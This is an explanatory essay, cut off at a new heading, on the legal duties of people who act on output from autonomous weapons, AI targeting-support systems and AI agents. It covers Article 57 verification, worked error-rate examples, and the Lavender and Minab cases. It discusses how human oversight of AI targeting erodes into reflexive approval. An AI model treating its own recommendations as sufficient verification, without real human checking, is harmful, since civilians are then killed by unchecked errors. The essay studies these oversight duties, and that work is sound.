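# The duties of people who act on instructions from autonomous weapons and AI agents

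## Who acts on a machine's output, and in what role

A soldier, official or employee who receives a target, alert, recommendation or instruction from a computer system has legal duties to meet before acting on it. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes AI-based decision support as fully integrated into current armed conflicts, mostly in planning and targeting, before anyone uses force. The duties come from several fields of law rather than a single treaty or statute, and they vary with the kind of system, the person's role and the kind of output.

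Machine output is anything a system presents to a person, from a score on a screen to an order to go somewhere. An operator, in the broad sense, is anyone who activates, supervises or approves a system, or who carries out what it recommends or orders. Military usage is narrower. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. This definition excludes a shop assistant who works shifts assigned by a scheduling program and, arguably, an intelligence officer who approves a list of targets.

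### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape or radar signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of, for example, one type of military vehicle. The user therefore knows the profile but not which object will match it, or exactly when and where. Such weapons don't require AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons.

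The US Navy has had a less crude autonomous weapon, the Phalanx, since 1980. This large Gatling gun protects ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. A sailor normally controls it directly, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track, and the gun then engages them by itself. Most autonomous weapons now in use similarly fire at missiles, radars or warships, away from civilians, while a person watches and can intervene. Some newer weapons, such as the V2U, a Russian drone from 2025, may be exceptions. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U as autonomous, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites reports that it can find and attack targets with no operator involved at any point.

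A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a target or action, leaving the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Image-recognition models then pick out vehicles and buildings, and language models search text for clues to an enemy's location or intentions. By Palantir's account, users can also set rules that trigger an alert and ask the system questions in plain English. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support system causes harm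 only if a person believes it and acts on it.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, accounts or other people. Info Data's *Chi sono i nuovi "braccianti" dell'IA (fra cui diversi italiani)?* (2026) describes how an agent calls on databases, software or other models, monitors the results and changes its approach when something fails. In San Francisco, the research company Andon Labs put an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop with human staff. The agent eventually dismissed a worker who had missed 17 of 23 shifts. It had lost track of the absences, partly because its working memory was limited. MixNews' *Нейросеть Claude впервые уволила сотрудника* (2026), drawing on a report in Time, adds that a company employee had pointed the agent to the forgotten staff rules and insisted that it deal with the matter.

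These categories describe how equipment is used as much as the equipment itself. The Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself, so the same battery can be an autonomous weapon at one time and not at another. Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision-support system also becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if its operators passively approve whatever it recommends. Agents are even harder to classify. Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which agents plan and execute several steps alongside human staff, and Just Security observes that it is unclear where this would fall under the Pentagon's definitions.

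### Four roles

The person who **activates** a system that then acts alone makes the last human decision before the effect. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the user must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If it began later, it would be less clear what the user must assess before activation.

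Someone who **supervises** watches the system act and can stop it. The US directive describes a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If the supervisor is distracted, the system carries on. When a person **approves** each output, nothing happens until that person agrees. This is in principle a much stronger safeguard, but it weakens as approval becomes a habit, because someone who approves by reflex lets through the same errors as a supervisor who fails to intervene.

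Another person **carries out** what the system has proposed, such as the pilot who flies to the coordinates, the police officer who makes the arrest or the worker who runs the errand. This person often knows the least about the system and may not know that a machine had any part in the instruction. The pilot still has legal duties. The ICRC says that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and the Pentagon requires those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to take appropriate care and comply with the law of war.

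One person can change roles in seconds. A Patriot crew member who switches the battery to auto-fire stops approving engagements and starts supervising them. More often, several people have different roles in handling the same output. Each has only a partial view and is tempted to assume that someone else has checked the output.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate describes the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches three such descriptions to the categories in the US directive. A human is *in the loop* when the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A human is *on the loop* when the operator can monitor the weapon and halt its attack, and *out of the loop* when the weapon selects and engages targets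 without further intervention. These roughly correspond to the approver, the supervisor and the activator, but there is no label for a person who only carries out an instruction.

The labels show where a person could affect the outcome, but not what the person knows, how long they have, or whether they look at anything besides the machine's output. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that some weapons technically have a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of it. Approval can be just as limited, since an officer who clicks "yes" after five seconds and one who studies the drone footage for an hour both count as in the loop.

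Even the strictest label, "semi-autonomous", covers weapons that make part of the choice of target themselves. Under the US directive, such a weapon may engage a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a swarm of drones is launched at a formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt them one by one based on the operator's original selection.

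Sellers and users also apply the labels differently. Anduril, a US arms manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which would put the operator in the loop.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, would drop the "loop" vocabulary. One objection is that "loop" implies continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided missiles lack once they are in the air. Another is that the word confuses two levels of command. A commander who authorised the mission hours ago is always "in the loop" in some sense, even though nobody may be watching the individual shot. Horowitz prefers the term "human judgement", exercised by an accountable person before force is used. This makes it clearer who answers for the decision, but it is no better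 at measuring how carefully that person checked. A Phalanx crew is only "on the loop" if it confirms that the surrounding sea and air are clear of civilian traffic, switches to automatic mode and then watches the gun work. Yet it may have checked far more than someone "in the loop" who approves targets one at a time all night.

### Information, recommendation and instruction

Machine output comes in three kinds. *Information* describes or predicts something, such as where a vehicle is or that a convoy will probably turn north. A *recommendation* proposes an act, such as striking the vehicle. An *instruction* tells a person to do something. The boundary between information and recommendation is not sharp, because software that ranks targets or filters reports influences which ones people see. An analyst who receives only the top ten has in effect received a recommendation.

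People are used to obeying instructions, but a machine holds no rank or public office and employs nobody, so its instruction binds a person only if a human or legal authority backs it. That authority can be a commander who has ordered the unit to follow the system, an employer who has told staff to take their tasks from it, a contract, or a statute. Without such backing, the output is a request, even if it is worded as a command. If the dismissal in San Francisco had legal force, that force came from the worker's employer.

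AI agents can use the website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, to find people, post paid errands and handle the payment. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir* notes that under the site's terms the client who runs the agent remains responsible for its actions and must pay the people it recruits. AI agents also hire people less often than the publicity suggests. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* reports that a researcher counted 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled as posted by humans and 72 as posted by AI agents or bots, though there was no way to verify the labels.

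Organisations can also decide in advance how much authority to give a machine's output. Since September 2026 the Pentagon has treated AI-generated code as unverified input, and its developers remain fully accountable for that code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches, civil penalties or refusals of benefits. A 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive this ban where other law allows, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

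### The law that applies, and to whom

Five fields of law matter.

- International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, and it includes the duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, to do everything feasible to verify a target.
- International criminal law defines war crimes and other grave offences for which a court can convict an individual.
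- Military discipline, which each country sets for its own forces, obliges soldiers to obey lawful orders and punishes neglect of duty.
- Civilian AI and data protection law, above all in the European Union, requires human oversight of some AI systems and restricts decisions about people that rest on automated processing alone.
- Negligence law makes a person or organisation pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

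These fields rest on a distinction between the responsibility of a state and the guilt of an individual. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces. If they break IHL, it must stop the violation and make reparation, whether or not any soldier committed a crime. An individual's criminal guilt depends on what that person did and, usually, on what they knew or intended. For example, if a headquarters skips a check it could easily have made and its aircraft destroy a family's house, the state may well have broken the law even if no one at the headquarters had the state of mind that a war-crimes conviction requires. Neither the state nor the individual can pass responsibility to the software. Blanchard and Bruun write that responsibility rests with humans, both as agents of the state and as individuals.

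### Ninety seconds

In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published a scenario that involves most of these distinctions. At 02:47 a recommendation to strike, from a model supplied by a coalition partner, appears on an Australian officer's screen. The target is one of seven on a list that the headquarters has been working through since the previous shift. The officer has never met anyone in the partner intelligence cell that spent sixteen hours building a picture of the target's daily movements. The model's confidence is 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 to give advice.

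The decision-support system produces a recommendation, and the officer's role is to approve it. This is usually called having a human in the loop. But the officer did not build the model, cannot fully audit it, and has to trust the partner's work on the target as much as the score.

If the score were well calibrated for conditions like these, the model would correctly identify about 94 of every 100 targets with that score. If all seven targets on the list had the same score and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35 per cent. The officer cannot establish in 90 seconds whether anyone has tested the calibration in this theatre. Even a perfect identification score would not show that the strike is lawful, because it does not account for who else is in the building.

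The officer in the scenario uses some of the time to ask the legal officer whether they are operating to the partner's standard or their own. According to The Cove, an Australian commander answers to Australian law, not to a partner's standard, and Australia's published military doctrine does not yet define how to handle such a recommendation. The officer puts one improvised question to the partner's intelligence staff and authorises the strike, which goes as planned. If the building had turned out to be a family's home, the officer would have had the same screen, 0.94 figure and 90-second window to cite in defence of the strike.

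## The duty to verify a target before an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I is the main law governing what the Australian officer should do with those 90 seconds. States adopted it in 1977 for people who worked from maps, photographs and radio reports. It has no separate standard for targets that software proposes, so the arguments about machine output are mostly about what a few of its ordinary words mean, especially "decide", "verify" and "feasible".

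### What Article 57 requires

The article contains seven relevant duties, which differ in whom they bind and in how far practical difficulty excuses a failure. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence research centre, cautions that readers must work out what each duty requires of the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Limit |
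|---|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Not specified | Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects | None |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | Verify the target | Everything feasible |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm | All feasible precautions |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | None |
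| 57(2)(b) | Not specified | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it is unlawful | None in the text |
| 57(2)(c) | Not specified | Warn civilians whom the attack may affect | Unless circumstances do not permit |
| 57(3) | Not specified | Among targets of similar military value, pick the one least dangerous to civilians | When a choice is possible |

Verifying a target means establishing that it is a military objective, that it has no special protection (such as that given to hospitals), and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids the attack. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because those circumstances can change, a check can go out of date. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle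 that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. It meets the definition only while the army uses it that way. A tank is a military objective by nature, and its status rarely changes.

The duty also requires attackers to verify that the object they are about to strike is the one that was classified as a military target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, imagines a factory that analysts study carefully and rightly classify as military. The pilots then have to attack from so high up that they can't tell it from similar civilian factories. If the duty to verify ended with the analysts, the pilots could carelessly mistake a civilian factory for the target and still attack it lawfully. A similar mistake happened in May 1999, when a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav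 arms-procurement agency but had worked out the wrong location for it.

Software can make verifying a target harder. A soldier who sees someone in enemy uniform classifies and locates that person at the same time. A system that searches data for likely fighters and locates them days later can err at either step. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only about 90 per cent of the time.

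A precaution is "feasible" if it is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf reads this as requiring planners to take a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, risk to their own troops or missed targets. Most rules of IHL don't depend on such a comparison. For example, an army may not deliberately bomb a civilian's house even if sparing it would have military disadvantages.

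Suppose a precaution halves the share of civilians among the people a system proposes as targets. It removes one civilian from every ten names if two in ten were civilians, but only one from every 200 names if one in 100 were. A delay that is clearly worthwhile for the less accurate system may therefore not be worthwhile for the more accurate one. Wolf adds that weighing delay against civilians spared need not follow the proportionality test for expected civilian deaths. Neither Wolf nor the treaty specifies how much delay is justified to save a life.

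Attackers still have a duty to cancel or suspend an attack after deciding to carry it out. Under the treaty, this duty applies once a problem "becomes apparent", while the ICRC's version of the customary rule requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC concludes that instructions issued before an attack are never sufficient precautions on their own, and that attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

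### When doubt remains

If a diligent check leaves doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the person counts as one under Article 50(1). Under Article 52(3), if it is unclear whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. This second presumption doesn't apply to tanks or artillery positions.

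Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Some states have resisted the reading that any doubt is enough, which would mean armies could hardly ever attack a fighter out of uniform. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that the article doesn't override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. The ICRC asks whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack".

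The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but customary law binds them too. The ICRC's study of customary law lists the duty to verify as Rule 16, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* applies that duty to the whole targeting process, including any stage that uses AI. The exact content of the customary rule is less certain. At a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), a speaker giving personal views, not those of the Israeli military, accepted that customary law requires some precautions but said that states disagree about how closely the customary rule follows the wording of Article 57.

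The United States has changed its position on targets whose status is in doubt. The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* said that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. Under the July 2023 revision, commanders and other decision-makers must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

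The Protocol and the revised manual can still lead to different results. A US officer might find that the information indicates a military objective even though some doubt remains. An officer bound by the Protocol would have to ask how serious that doubt is. Under both rules, a lack of information counts against the attack.

### Whether an approver "decides"

Article 57 mentions no rank. Switzerland at first declared that the duties in its second paragraph bound only commanders at battalion level and above, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. Under the British military's 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict, the duty depends on discretion, so it can fall on anyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. People who merely carry out orders must still cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

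By this test, an officer who is free to reject a machine's recommendation decides on the attack, even if officers in that post almost never reject one. But the officer chooses between "yes" and "no" using facts that other people and the software have selected. In *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of a three-part study published by Just Security, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco argues that human control over these weapons is spread across designers, commanders and operators. Operators, who guide, observe and terminate, are the final safeguard but in some ways have the least control. Trabucco therefore wants militaries to put more of the safeguards into design and command, where people have time to think.

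Trabucco argues about where checks work best but does not settle who "decides" under Article 57. Several people can plan or decide on the same attack, and each must do what is feasible from their own position. An approver with live video must watch it, while one who sees only a summary can at least ask whether anyone has watched the video.

The duties of someone who only carries out an attack are less clear. The treaty puts the duty to verify only on those who plan or decide on an attack. The ICRC goes further, taking the view that people who carry out an attack must also judge its lawfulness. The outline in its teaching page *Precautions in attack* matches the treaty, listing verification among the additional obligations of those who plan or decide, and cancellation among the general ones. People who only carry out an attack therefore still have the duties to take constant care and to cancel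 or suspend the attack, and the ban on attacking civilians binds them, as it binds everyone.

In the Belgrade case, a committee of experts advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought that the aircrew should not be held responsible for having been given the wrong target. That seems fair to a crew with a set of coordinates, but it shows that the duty to cancel an attack requires little of people who can see very little. A pilot who sees children in a courtyard has to break off the attack, but a person who sees only coordinates and a score will almost never reach the point where an error "becomes apparent". Classing approvers as mere executors would therefore leave them with almost no duty to check the target, which is a good reason to treat them as people who decide.

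### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a check by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available beforehand, not by how the attack turned out. In its 2000 report to the prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, the same committee of experts called the duty to do everything feasible high but not absolute. It said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct the forces to use their available technical means to identify targets. Commanders and aircrew keep some discretion over which resources to use.

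The phrase "reasonable military commander" comes from another part of the report, which discusses how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh them differently, and proposed the commander's view as the standard. The report was advice rather than a judgment, and the prosecutor opened no investigation.

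The tribunal's judges developed a similar test in 2003, when they convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. They judged whether an attack was disproportionate by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. The prosecution also had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

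Doubt about whether a person is a civilian counts in that person's favour before an attack, but at a trial doubt counts in favour of the accused. An officer can therefore avoid conviction because their belief about the target was not plainly unreasonable, even if they failed to do everything feasible to verify it.

Lawyers disagree about how an honest mistake affects the lawfulness of an attack, as two articles on the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 show. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) doubts that a good-faith mistake about a building breaches the principle of distinction, but considers a breach of the duty of precautions almost certain. The Just Security article is stricter and argues that a factually wrong classification cannot satisfy the requirement of military necessity.

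The general law of state responsibility gives the stricter view some support. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* describes it as an objective standard, under which a state that retaliates on the basis of wrong facts does so at its own risk. Article 57, however, defines the breach partly by what the attacker could have found out. International lawyer Marko Milanovic points out, and Völkerrechtsblog repeats, that journalists could identify the building in Minab as civilian from open sources. It is hard to call a mistake reasonable if outsiders can avoid it with public information.

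Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the standard itself may change if fast, automated targeting becomes normal, with "reasonable" and "feasible" coming to mean whatever people can manage at that speed. A commander who spends 90 seconds on a target would then look reasonable because all the others do the same.

The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon or method, and that the rules may require the attacker to choose that alternative. For decision-support systems, Wolf similarly treats the choice between a faster and a more accurate way of classifying targets as a precaution in its own right. Under this approach, a court would also examine the decision to adopt the faster system, a decision that probably took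 months.

### Whether a machine's output can count as verification

One argument for relying on a tested system is that Article 57 does not prescribe a method of verification. Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), finds no rule of IHL that necessarily excludes "a degree of reliance on machines". Commanders have long relied on radar tracks and reports from people they have never met when deciding to attack. Some lawyers go further and read Article 57 as requiring a certain analysis but not requiring a human to perform it.

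Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a system must mistakenly flag more civilians as targets than human analysts do. If it flags fewer, the duty to take precautions may favour using it. The Belgrade committee thought that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. A commander could make the same argument about the occasional errors of a well-tested system.

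Much depends on whether the tests measured what makes something a lawful target. A radar that tracks an incoming missile measures this directly, but software that looks for members of an armed group usually can't. Wolf distinguishes features that settle a person's legal status, such as carrying ammunition for the group, from "proxy" features that only tend to accompany it, such as frequent changes of phone, which don't make anyone a lawful target.

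Proxies that work in one place may fail in another. If most fighters in the training data belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another, the software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. It will then flag civilians in places where they belong to the same ethnic group as the fighters.

Supporters of an independent check argue that a system's recommendation is the claim to be verified, so it can't also be the evidence for that claim. The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons is consistent with this argument. The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate the judgement that an attack is lawful to a machine process, and that technical features don't by themselves satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions.

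Wolf describes two ways for a person to catch a target that the system has wrongly flagged. One is a plausibility test, in which the operator looks at the proposed target and some of the system's own data and judges whether the target looks right. The other is to check the target against information the system did not use. The plausibility test is quicker, but the operator probably cannot retrace a calculation that uses many features in the time available, and may trust the system too much. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the law presupposes that people have a real ability to assess and challenge information before an attack. They defend the "friction" that slows a targeting process, because it gives people room for doubt and legal assessment.

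However, a rule that always required an independent check would go too far. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and the incoming object is plainly military. Such a rule would forbid them to use the ship's Phalanx gun until a second source had confirmed the target.

On the middle view, the check required depends on the time available, the stakes and the system's known error rate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) takes this approach to autonomous weapons, arguing that the relevant question is when commanders must take greater care, rather than the technology itself. Wolf's account of feasibility supports the same view, because a check saves more civilians when the system makes more mistakes.

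This view fits the treaty best, since "feasible" already varies with circumstances. But a commander who doesn't know the system's error rate has no basis for deciding that a further check is unnecessary, so Wolf treats measuring that rate as the first possible precaution. When the target is a person out of uniform or a building that looks civilian, it makes sense to require an independent check until someone has measured the error rate in similar conditions.

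### What a second check is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It flags 900 of the fighters (90 per cent) and 990 of the other 99,000 people (1 per cent). About 52 per cent of the 1,890 people it flags are therefore not fighters, and an independent check could identify many of them before an attack.

The system sorts 98.9 per cent of the population correctly and wrongly flags only one civilian in 100, yet 52 per cent of the people it flags are civilians. There are 99 times as many civilians as fighters, so a small error rate among civilians produces more flags than a high success rate among fighters. "False positive rate" can mean the share of civilians who are flagged (1 per cent) or the share of flagged people who are civilians (52 per cent), and anyone who reads a test report needs to know which one it gives.

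Now suppose analysts check every flag against evidence the system did not use, and this check passes 95 per cent of correct flags and 5 per cent of false ones. That leaves 855 fighters and about 50 civilians, so about 95 per cent of the people still flagged are fighters.

| Group | Fighters | Others | Share who are fighters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone screened | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by the system | 900 | 990 | 48% |
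| After an independent check | 855 | about 50 | 95% |
| After a check that shares half the system's false flags | 855 | about 520 | 62% |
| After a check that reads the same faulty record | 900 | 990 | 48% |

The calculation is simpler in odds. Before any screening, the odds that a person is a fighter are 1 to 99. The system flags 90 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of other people, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, giving 90 to 99. The independent check confirms 95 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of other people, so a confirmation multiplies the odds by 19, giving about 17 to 1. A check that only repeats the system's answer leaves the odds at 90 to 99.

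Real checks often fall somewhere in between. In the fourth row of the table, half of the false flags come from an error in a database that the analysts also consult, so the analysts miss all 495 of them. They catch 95 per cent of the other false flags, but only 62 per cent of the people still flagged after the check are fighters.

US officials later explained that reviewers had checked several databases to validate the target before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but that none gave the embassy's current location. China had moved the embassy in 1996. Each search that found no problem seemed to confirm the target, although all the databases had the same gap.

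An independent check also has military disadvantages. In the example, it removes 45 real fighters from the list, on top of the 100 the system never flagged, and reviewing 1,890 files at ten minutes each takes 315 hours. But it removes about 940 civilians too, and a headquarters with days to spare could hardly call the review infeasible. Even afterwards, about one person in 20 on the list is a civilian. The Protocol does not specify whether this is enough doubt to trigger the presumption of civilian status, and the analysts would still have to ask what they could find out about each person.

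The result also depends on where the army uses the system. If 10,000 of the 100,000 people were fighters, about 91 per cent of the flags would be correct. With the same software, the figure would be about 8 per cent if only 100 were fighters. An error rate measured around a military base may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate in a city far from the fighting.

### The 90-second decision

The Australian officer decides on the attack because the officer can refuse the partner's recommendation. Australia is a party to the Protocol, so Article 57 and both presumptions apply in full.

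The 0.94 on the screen could stand for several things. The invented system could truthfully show 0.90 for the share of fighters it detects, 0.99 for the share of civilians it doesn't flag, or 0.48 for the share of its flags that are correct. The officer needs the last figure to judge whether a flag is likely to be correct, and that figure holds only for a similar population. If the partner has calibrated the score for this theatre, 0.94 is evidence that the model has identified the target correctly. But the officer can't learn from the score how old the underlying record is or what the building is used for tonight.

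If only one question can be asked, the most useful may be whether the model used the material that the partner's intelligence cell gathered. If it did, the conclusions of the cell and the model rest partly on the same material. If it did not, and the cell's analysts reached the same conclusion separately, they have already provided the independent check.

The answer matters most if the score is inflated. The check in the invented example raises accuracy from 94 to 99.7 per cent for a good model, and from 50 to 95 per cent for one that is right only half the time. The officer does not know which model they are using, but an independent check would make this much less dangerous.

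What else the officer can feasibly do depends on the reason for the 90-second limit. If the target is about to fire on friendly troops, the officer may only have time to ask one question and look at live imagery. If the limit is only the time that headquarters allots to each target on its list, the officer can leave this one for later, and whoever set the limit has to justify it as part of planning the attack. When the building is normally a home and nobody can explain why it is now a military objective, the officer has to treat it as a home.

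The duty continues after the officer authorises the strike. If the partner replies ten seconds later that the building was last observed a month ago, the officer must try to stop the attack for as long as the weapon can still be called off.

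## How checking worked in Gaza and before the Minab school strike

Outsiders rarely learn what people looked at before they approved an attack, but two recent cases are partial exceptions. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers told journalists how they approved targets proposed by a system called Lavender. In Minab, a town in southern Iran, a US strike on a primary school on 28 February 2026 led to a military investigation, parts of which officials have described to reporters. Most of the detail in both cases comes from unnamed insiders, and neither military has published its target files.

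### The officers' account of Lavender

+972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the officers' account in April 2024. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023 told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak the system listed about 37,000 people as suspected fighters, a number that rose and fell with the cut-off score the army chose.

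The developers trained Lavender on data about known members, and the system then searched the population for people with similar features, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known fighter or often changing phones or addresses. These features are proxies in Wolf's sense. An officer who had worked with the developers said the training data also included civil defence workers, so the system may have learned to score rescuers as fighters.

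About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas roughly 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the reasons for a score or the raw intelligence behind it. An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, for example by listening to a recording of the target's voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when the target had entered the family home, and the air force bombed it, often at night. One officer recalled attacks on houses when the intended target was not there.

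Checking a sample was a useful precaution. Measuring the error rate is the first step Wolf recommends, and a random sample of 400 names would measure a 10 per cent error rate to within about three percentage points. But the staff tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police, so not everyone affiliated with it was a fighter. The result also applied only to the cut-off score in use at the time. Officers said that they attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran short, and the error rate among those people was probably higher.

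Even taken at face value, a 10 per cent error rate means that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake, and listening for a man's voice would have cleared few of them. The officers listed typical mistakes: police and civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, people who shared a fighter's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. Most of them were probably men. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 names were wrong and 20 of those 100 were women. The check would remove the 20 women and leave 80 mistakes among 980 names, lowering the error rate from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent.

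Before this war, officers told Abraham, the army reserved this kind of attack at home for senior commanders and approved each one only after a long process of cross-checking. That full process might have been impossible for 37,000 people, but the checks could have been much longer than 20 seconds. Ten minutes a name would have taken about 6,200 hours, or roughly 15 working days for a team of 50. Such a delay has a military disadvantage, because a fighter who is at home tonight may be back in a tunnel tomorrow. Yet a junior fighter asleep beside his family is a less urgent threat than a missile approaching a ship, and a mistake could also kill everyone else in the house. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter.

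### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement the Guardian published that month. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources to give analysts up-to-date information on members of armed groups, not a list of people the army may attack. The military said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law and the military's own rules.

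The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. In both, software combines intelligence about individuals and a person approves the target. The accounts differ on whether the software predicts who is a fighter and, more importantly for the duty to verify, whether analysts carried out the independent examination. A directive requiring that examination does not prove it took place, and the six officers could describe only their own experience, which may not represent every unit. Logs showing how long analysts kept each file open, and what else they consulted, would do much to resolve whether they carried it out.

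An officer who had used Lavender also defended it, saying that a statistical system deserved more trust than a grieving soldier. This is a fair point, since many of the people checking targets in October 2023 had just lost friends. It supports using the system to propose names, but the 20-second human check still added very little to the system's accuracy.

Later reporting has backed up some of the facts surrounding Lavender but has not tested the system itself. In December 2024 the New York Times found that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on lower-ranking fighters. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that, as of May 2025, listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then,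 so the fighters on the list made up about 17 per cent of the dead. The military called the figures incorrect.

The 17 per cent figure doesn't measure Lavender's accuracy. It counts relatives who died beside a correctly identified fighter, and it leaves out fighters whom the army killed without learning their names. It also doesn't separate Lavender's targets from those that came from other sources. The only known measurement of Lavender's accuracy is the army's own sample, as the officers described it.

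### How a school stayed on the target list

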